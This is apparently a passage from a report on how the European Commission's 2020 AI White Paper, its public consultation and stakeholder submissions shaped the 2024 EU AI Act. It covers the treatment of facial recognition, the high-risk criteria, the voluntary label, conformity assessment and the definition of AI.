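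For AI that was not high-risk, the Commission suggested a voluntary label. A company could choose to meet the high-risk requirements, or a similar set written for the label, and display a quality mark. Once it chose to use the label, the requirements would be binding. This gave a possible legal form to the Commission's 2019 idea of a European "brand" of trustworthy AI. The expert group had addressed its seven requirements to everyone who makes or uses AI, but the Commission now proposed to make a version of them compulsory for a minority of systems and optional for the rest.

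### Facial recognition, before and after the leak

Remote biometric identification was the sixth type of requirement, and the only one without any specific rules. The European Commission defined it as identifying several people at a distance, in a public space and on a continuing basis, by checking their faces or other bodily features against a database. This would include a camera that searches a crowd for wanted people, but not an airport gate that compares one traveller's face with their passport photo, because the gate only confirms who that person is.

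A draft of the White Paper that leaked in January 2020 went further than the published version. According to press reports, it included the option of banning facial recognition in public places for three to five years while researchers and regulators worked out how to assess and manage the risks. The ban would have had exceptions for research and security. *High-risk AI*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, notes that the published version left out the draft's fuller treatment of surveillance technology.

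Dropping the ban was at most a small retreat. The leaked text listed it as one option among several, and the Commission already had doubts about it there because it might hold back the technology. It preferred to rely on existing data protection law. But dropping the option also meant that the public could no longer support or reject a concrete proposal for a ban in the consultation.

In the final version, the Commission explained that EU law already prohibits the use of biometric data to identify people, except under specific conditions. The main exception under the GDPR is for substantial public interest, and it requires a basis in law and suitable safeguards. Police forces come under a separate directive, which allows this use only when strictly necessary. The Commission promised a "broad European debate" on which circumstances, "if any", might justify remote biometric identification in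 public places, and on common safeguards.

The White Paper called for a European debate on the circumstances, "if any", that might justify remote biometric identification in public places. This wording left room for a ban but postponed the decision, on a subject the expert group had been discussing since 2018. In the meantime, a police force that wanted to scan crowds for known faces had to comply with existing data protection rules, and the Commission proposed nothing that would stop a force that complied.

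## What did the public consultation say, and what did the Commission change?

The Commission published the White Paper on 19 February 2020 and opened it to public comment the same day. It extended the original deadline of 19 May to 14 June. The online questionnaire had three parts, covering how to support the development and use of AI, what a future law should contain, and how to deal with safety and liability.

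The consultation received 1,215 replies: 406 from citizens, 352 from companies and business associations, 160 from civil society organisations (including trade unions), 152 from academic and research institutions, 73 from public authorities and 72 from others. An early summary, which Wahl reported in December 2020, put the total at more than 1,250. The Commission also received over 450 position papers, most from people who had also filled in the questionnaire.

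Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages do not measure public opinion in Europe. Each reply also counted once, whether it came from a student or from an association with thousands of member companies. In their *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Commission, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) found partly coordinated replies from non-governmental organisations (NGOs) to at least two open questions. On one of these, 19 respondents asked for an assessment of effects on fundamental rights before a system is used, a number that a small campaign could produce. The consultation is a better guide to which objections people had and how companies, campaigners and citizens differed.

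### Answers to the questionnaire

Of those who replied, 42% wanted a new law on AI, 33% thought existing laws might need changes, and 3% thought existing law was enough. The responses supported a course the Commission had largely chosen already. An introductory note to the final AI Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, attributes the turn towards legislation to the legal gaps the expert group had pointed out, demands from civil society, and some companies' wish for legal certainty. All three came before the White Paper.

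The proposed requirements were popular. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the later bill, the share of respondents who called each one important or very important ranged from 83% for record-keeping to 89% for information and for robustness and accuracy, with training data and human oversight in between. Clear rules on liability and safety, which the Commission listed alongside the requirements, got 91%. But it is easy to agree that an AI system should be accurate, and the Commission did not ask in this question what trade-offs respondents would accept to achieve that.

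Respondents disagreed more about which systems the requirements should cover. While 42.5% supported limiting new duties to high-risk uses, 30.6% doubted that this was right. Among businesses, 54.6% supported the limit. More civil society organisations opposed it than supported it, and several warned that it could create loopholes for supposedly low-risk systems, for instance in data protection.

The Commission also asked whether people agreed with its definition of high risk, which required both a risky sector and a risky use. Of the 1,215 people who took part in the consultation, 449 answered this question, and 59% of those agreed. That is about 265 people, or 22% of all participants. The 766 who did not answer may have had no objection, or may not have understood the definition well enough to judge it, so the result does not show that most participants approved of it.

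On remote biometric identification, respondents could call for a complete ban, which the White Paper had not proposed:

| View on remote biometric identification in public places | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Never allow it | 28% |
| Allow it only once specific EU guidelines or legislation exist | 29.2% |
| Allow it only in certain cases and under conditions | 15% |
| Impose further special requirements | 4.5% |
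| No further guidelines or regulation needed | 6.2% |

The first two groups, 57% of respondents in total, wanted to keep the technology out of public places at least until the EU had rules for it. Support for a complete ban was highest among citizens, at 55.4%. Businesses were less interested or more permissive, as 30.2% had no opinion and 23.7% would allow the technology in certain cases and under conditions.

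On enforcement, 62% of respondents wanted to combine checks before a system goes on the market with supervision afterwards. Assessment by an outside body had 28% support and prior self-assessment by the developer had 21%, though businesses preferred self-assessment to outside assessment. Just over half (50.5%) thought the proposed voluntary label for AI that was not high-risk would be useful or very useful, while 34% disagreed. Public authorities, businesses and citizens tended to favour the label, and NGOs were divided.

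### What the position papers added

Andrea Renda and colleagues read 408 of the position papers. Renda, who led the study, had been a member of the expert group, and his team's job included recording what people thought of the group's definition of AI. There is little reason to suspect that he favoured the group, because the results were not flattering to it.

To count the main arguments, the team picked out up to three central points from each paper. These counts are minimums, because they leave out any paper that raised an objection only in passing.

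The most common complaint was about the term "high-risk", which at least 74 papers (18%) found unclear or in need of improvement. All types of respondent shared this view, but they disagreed on a remedy. Some found the category too broad and others too narrow. Many objected to having just two levels of risk, and at least six papers recommended the German Data Ethics Commission's five levels. Others suggested a matrix combining the severity of possible harm with the degree of human control.

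At least 19 papers found the two-step test of sector and use inadequate. At least five business associations and large companies opposed its reliance on sectors and preferred to consider the context of each use. Small companies may have seen it differently, since two of the three that discussed the test supported the sectoral approach. In its submission of 12 June 2020, SHERPA, an AI ethics research project, also expressed concern about the Commission's framework for assessing high-risk systems.

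The White Paper had no explicit legal definition of AI, so the team compared each submitted paper with the expert group's definition. Most papers (286) did not mention how AI should be defined. Among the rest, 64 disagreed with the expert group's definition and 11 agreed. Of the 64 that disagreed, 37 called it too broad and 27 too narrow.

Businesses mostly found the definition too broad, by at least 24 to five. They feared that it would bring ordinary software under the law, and some respondents wanted to restrict it to machine learning. NGOs found the definition too narrow by eight to four, and academics by six to one. A common reason was that it did not explicitly include simpler automated decision-making systems. A crude scoring formula can wrongly refuse someone a benefit, and the harm is the same whether or not the formula counts as artificial intelligence.

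The position papers also show how much the results depend on who responded. In the questionnaire, 28% wanted a complete ban on biometric identification in public places, but only 19 of the 408 position papers (4.7%) asked for one. Another seven favoured a moratorium, and 19 favoured strict conditions. Citizens, who supported a ban most strongly, seldom write position papers. Of the 93 papers that mentioned the technology, 34 came from business, and only one of those wanted a ban.

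The questionnaire let respondents name, in free text, the use of AI that worried them most. They most often named autonomous weapons (41 mentions), followed by biometric identification (34) and critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply (28). The expert group had also worried about the first two, but the Commission left military AI out of its 2021 proposal, as it had in the White Paper.

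### Industry, campaigners and the data protection supervisor

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued against the new conformity assessments in a submission that Renda and colleagues quote. It predicted "a significant bottleneck in the development and deployment of AI" if companies needed approval before selling a product. It argued that small companies without the time or money to get approval would avoid high-risk fields or launch their products outside Europe, and that European customers would have less choice.

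The study's cost estimates give this argument some support. For an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, the team expected an outside examination to cost about €16,800–23,000, or 10–14% of the development cost. Under an alternative procedure, the company would set up a quality management system for €193,000–330,000. This is more than the AI system cost to develop, although the company could spread the expense over several products. The team also found that qualified assessment bodies were extremely scarce. However, 344 of the 408 position papers did not explicitly mention the costs of regulation, and businesses that took a position on the proposed requirements were more likely to agree with them than not.

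Digital rights organisations thought the Commission had asked for too little. In January 2021, after the consultation had closed, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of such groups, and more than 60 other organisations sent the Commission an open letter calling for red lines. According to the Commission, they wanted prohibitions on social scoring, predictive policing, AI for allocating social security benefits, AI in border and migration control, and individual risk assessments in criminal law.

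The Commission replied in its impact assessment that most of these uses could be beneficial with appropriate safeguards. For example, it argued that AI could help authorities allocate scarce resources and might even reduce discrimination, since human officials can be biased too. The two sides differ on whether safeguards are enough. Better data and human oversight can reduce the number of mistakes a predictive policing system makes, but they do not address an objection to the police treating people as suspects on the basis of a prediction, however accurate it is.

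The European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority that oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, took a middle position in a June 2020 opinion. He accepted a risk-based approach but wanted more risk levels than high and low. He also wanted the law to protect communities and society as well as individuals, and to cover the EU's own institutions. He went further than the White Paper on biometrics and supported a moratorium on automated recognition of people's faces, voices, gait and other features in public places. The moratorium would last until the EU had held a proper debate and put safeguards in place.

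### From the White Paper to the AI Act

On 21 April 2021 the Commission proposed a regulation, the Artificial Intelligence Act, which dropped the sector test. In its impact assessment, the Commission explains that broad sectors are "not really helpful" for finding risky uses, because a court may use harmless software to manage documents, while a dangerous application may appear in a sector that nobody has listed. Some of the position papers had made much the same objection, but the Commission presents it as its own conclusion. It also kept to that conclusion when the European Parliament proposed a test based on sectors in October 2020.

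Under the new test, an AI system would be high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed an outside assessment, such as certain machines or medical devices, or if its use appeared on a list in the law. The Commission drew up the list from several sources, including 132 examples collected by international standards bodies and uses that respondents had named in the consultation. It judged each use by how severe and how likely the harm was, how many people it might affect, whether they could opt out, and whether anyone could reverse the result. The Commission could later change the list on its own, within limits.

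The White Paper had left unclear whether software that refuses credit card applications would count as high-risk. The list of high-risk uses resolved this by including the assessment of people's creditworthiness, whatever sector the lender belonged to. It also included recruitment, access to education, and several uses in policing, migration and the courts.

The proposal also had more than two levels of risk. The Commission placed a small group of systems with transparency obligations between the high-risk systems and the great majority, which would face no new duties. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with a chatbot, unless this was obvious, and label deep fakes (realistic but artificial images, sound or video), with some exceptions. The Commission also added a new category of prohibited practices above the high-risk group.

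The Commission proposed to ban AI that manipulates people subliminally or exploits the vulnerabilities of groups such as children in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm. It also proposed to ban general-purpose social scoring by public authorities, citing the NGOs' open letter, the expert group's 2019 recommendations and a report by the European Parliament. It did not include the questionnaire results among its reasons.

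For biometric identification in public places, the Commission chose to prohibit some uses and put strict conditions on others. It rejected a complete ban, which 28% of respondents had wanted, because this would prevent the police from using the technology even against an imminent terrorist threat. Respondents who had asked for specific legislation first got a legislative proposal, though they may not have agreed with its content.

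The Commission dropped the voluntary label and instead encouraged industry to write voluntary codes of conduct. It said that a label could be too complex and costly for small companies, that customers might confuse it with the CE mark that high-risk systems would carry, and that suitable standards for so many kinds of product would take a long time to write. It added that the idea had received "mixed reactions" in the consultation. Yet the label had a lead of 16.5 percentage points in the questionnaire, while the proposal to limit new duties to high-risk uses, which the Commission kept, had a lead of 12 points. Representatives of 14 member states had also called for a label. The position papers were less favourable, with at least 21 against the label and eight in favour. The Commission seems to have given more weight to arguments than to numbers in this decision.

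The Commission also moved closer to businesses' position on prior checks. For most of the listed uses, developers would carry out the conformity assessment themselves and then register the system in a public EU database. Outside assessors would mainly assess AI in products that already required outside assessment. More respondents had supported outside assessment than self-assessment, but the Commission reasoned that expertise in auditing AI was only just developing. It combined these checks with later supervision by national authorities, as 62% of respondents had wanted.

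Some NGOs had asked for a separate assessment of effects on fundamental rights. The Commission declined, reasoning that organisations using high-risk AI would normally have to assess its effects under data protection law anyway. It did include regulatory sandboxes, which at least 19 position papers had discussed and which let companies test new systems under an authority's supervision. It also proposed a European AI Board to coordinate national authorities, although more papers had asked for a full EU agency (24) than for a lighter committee or board (15).

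The Commission also replaced the expert group's definition of AI with a slightly adapted version of the OECD's, mainly because the OECD's did not depend on a particular technology and would make agreement with other countries easier. Business respondents had mostly complained that the expert group's definition was too broad. A year later, in October 2021, BusinessEurope's *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (2021), a position paper from the European employers' federation, called the new definition too broad and recommended going back to the expert group's.

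The European Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act in June 2024. Its preamble refers to the 2019 guidelines and lists the group's seven requirements as non-binding ethical principles that companies can use when drawing up codes of conduct. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to start applying on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in products. In July 2026 it was still consulting on draft guidelines for deciding which systems are high-risk, according to *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), a reply from the software industry association BSA.
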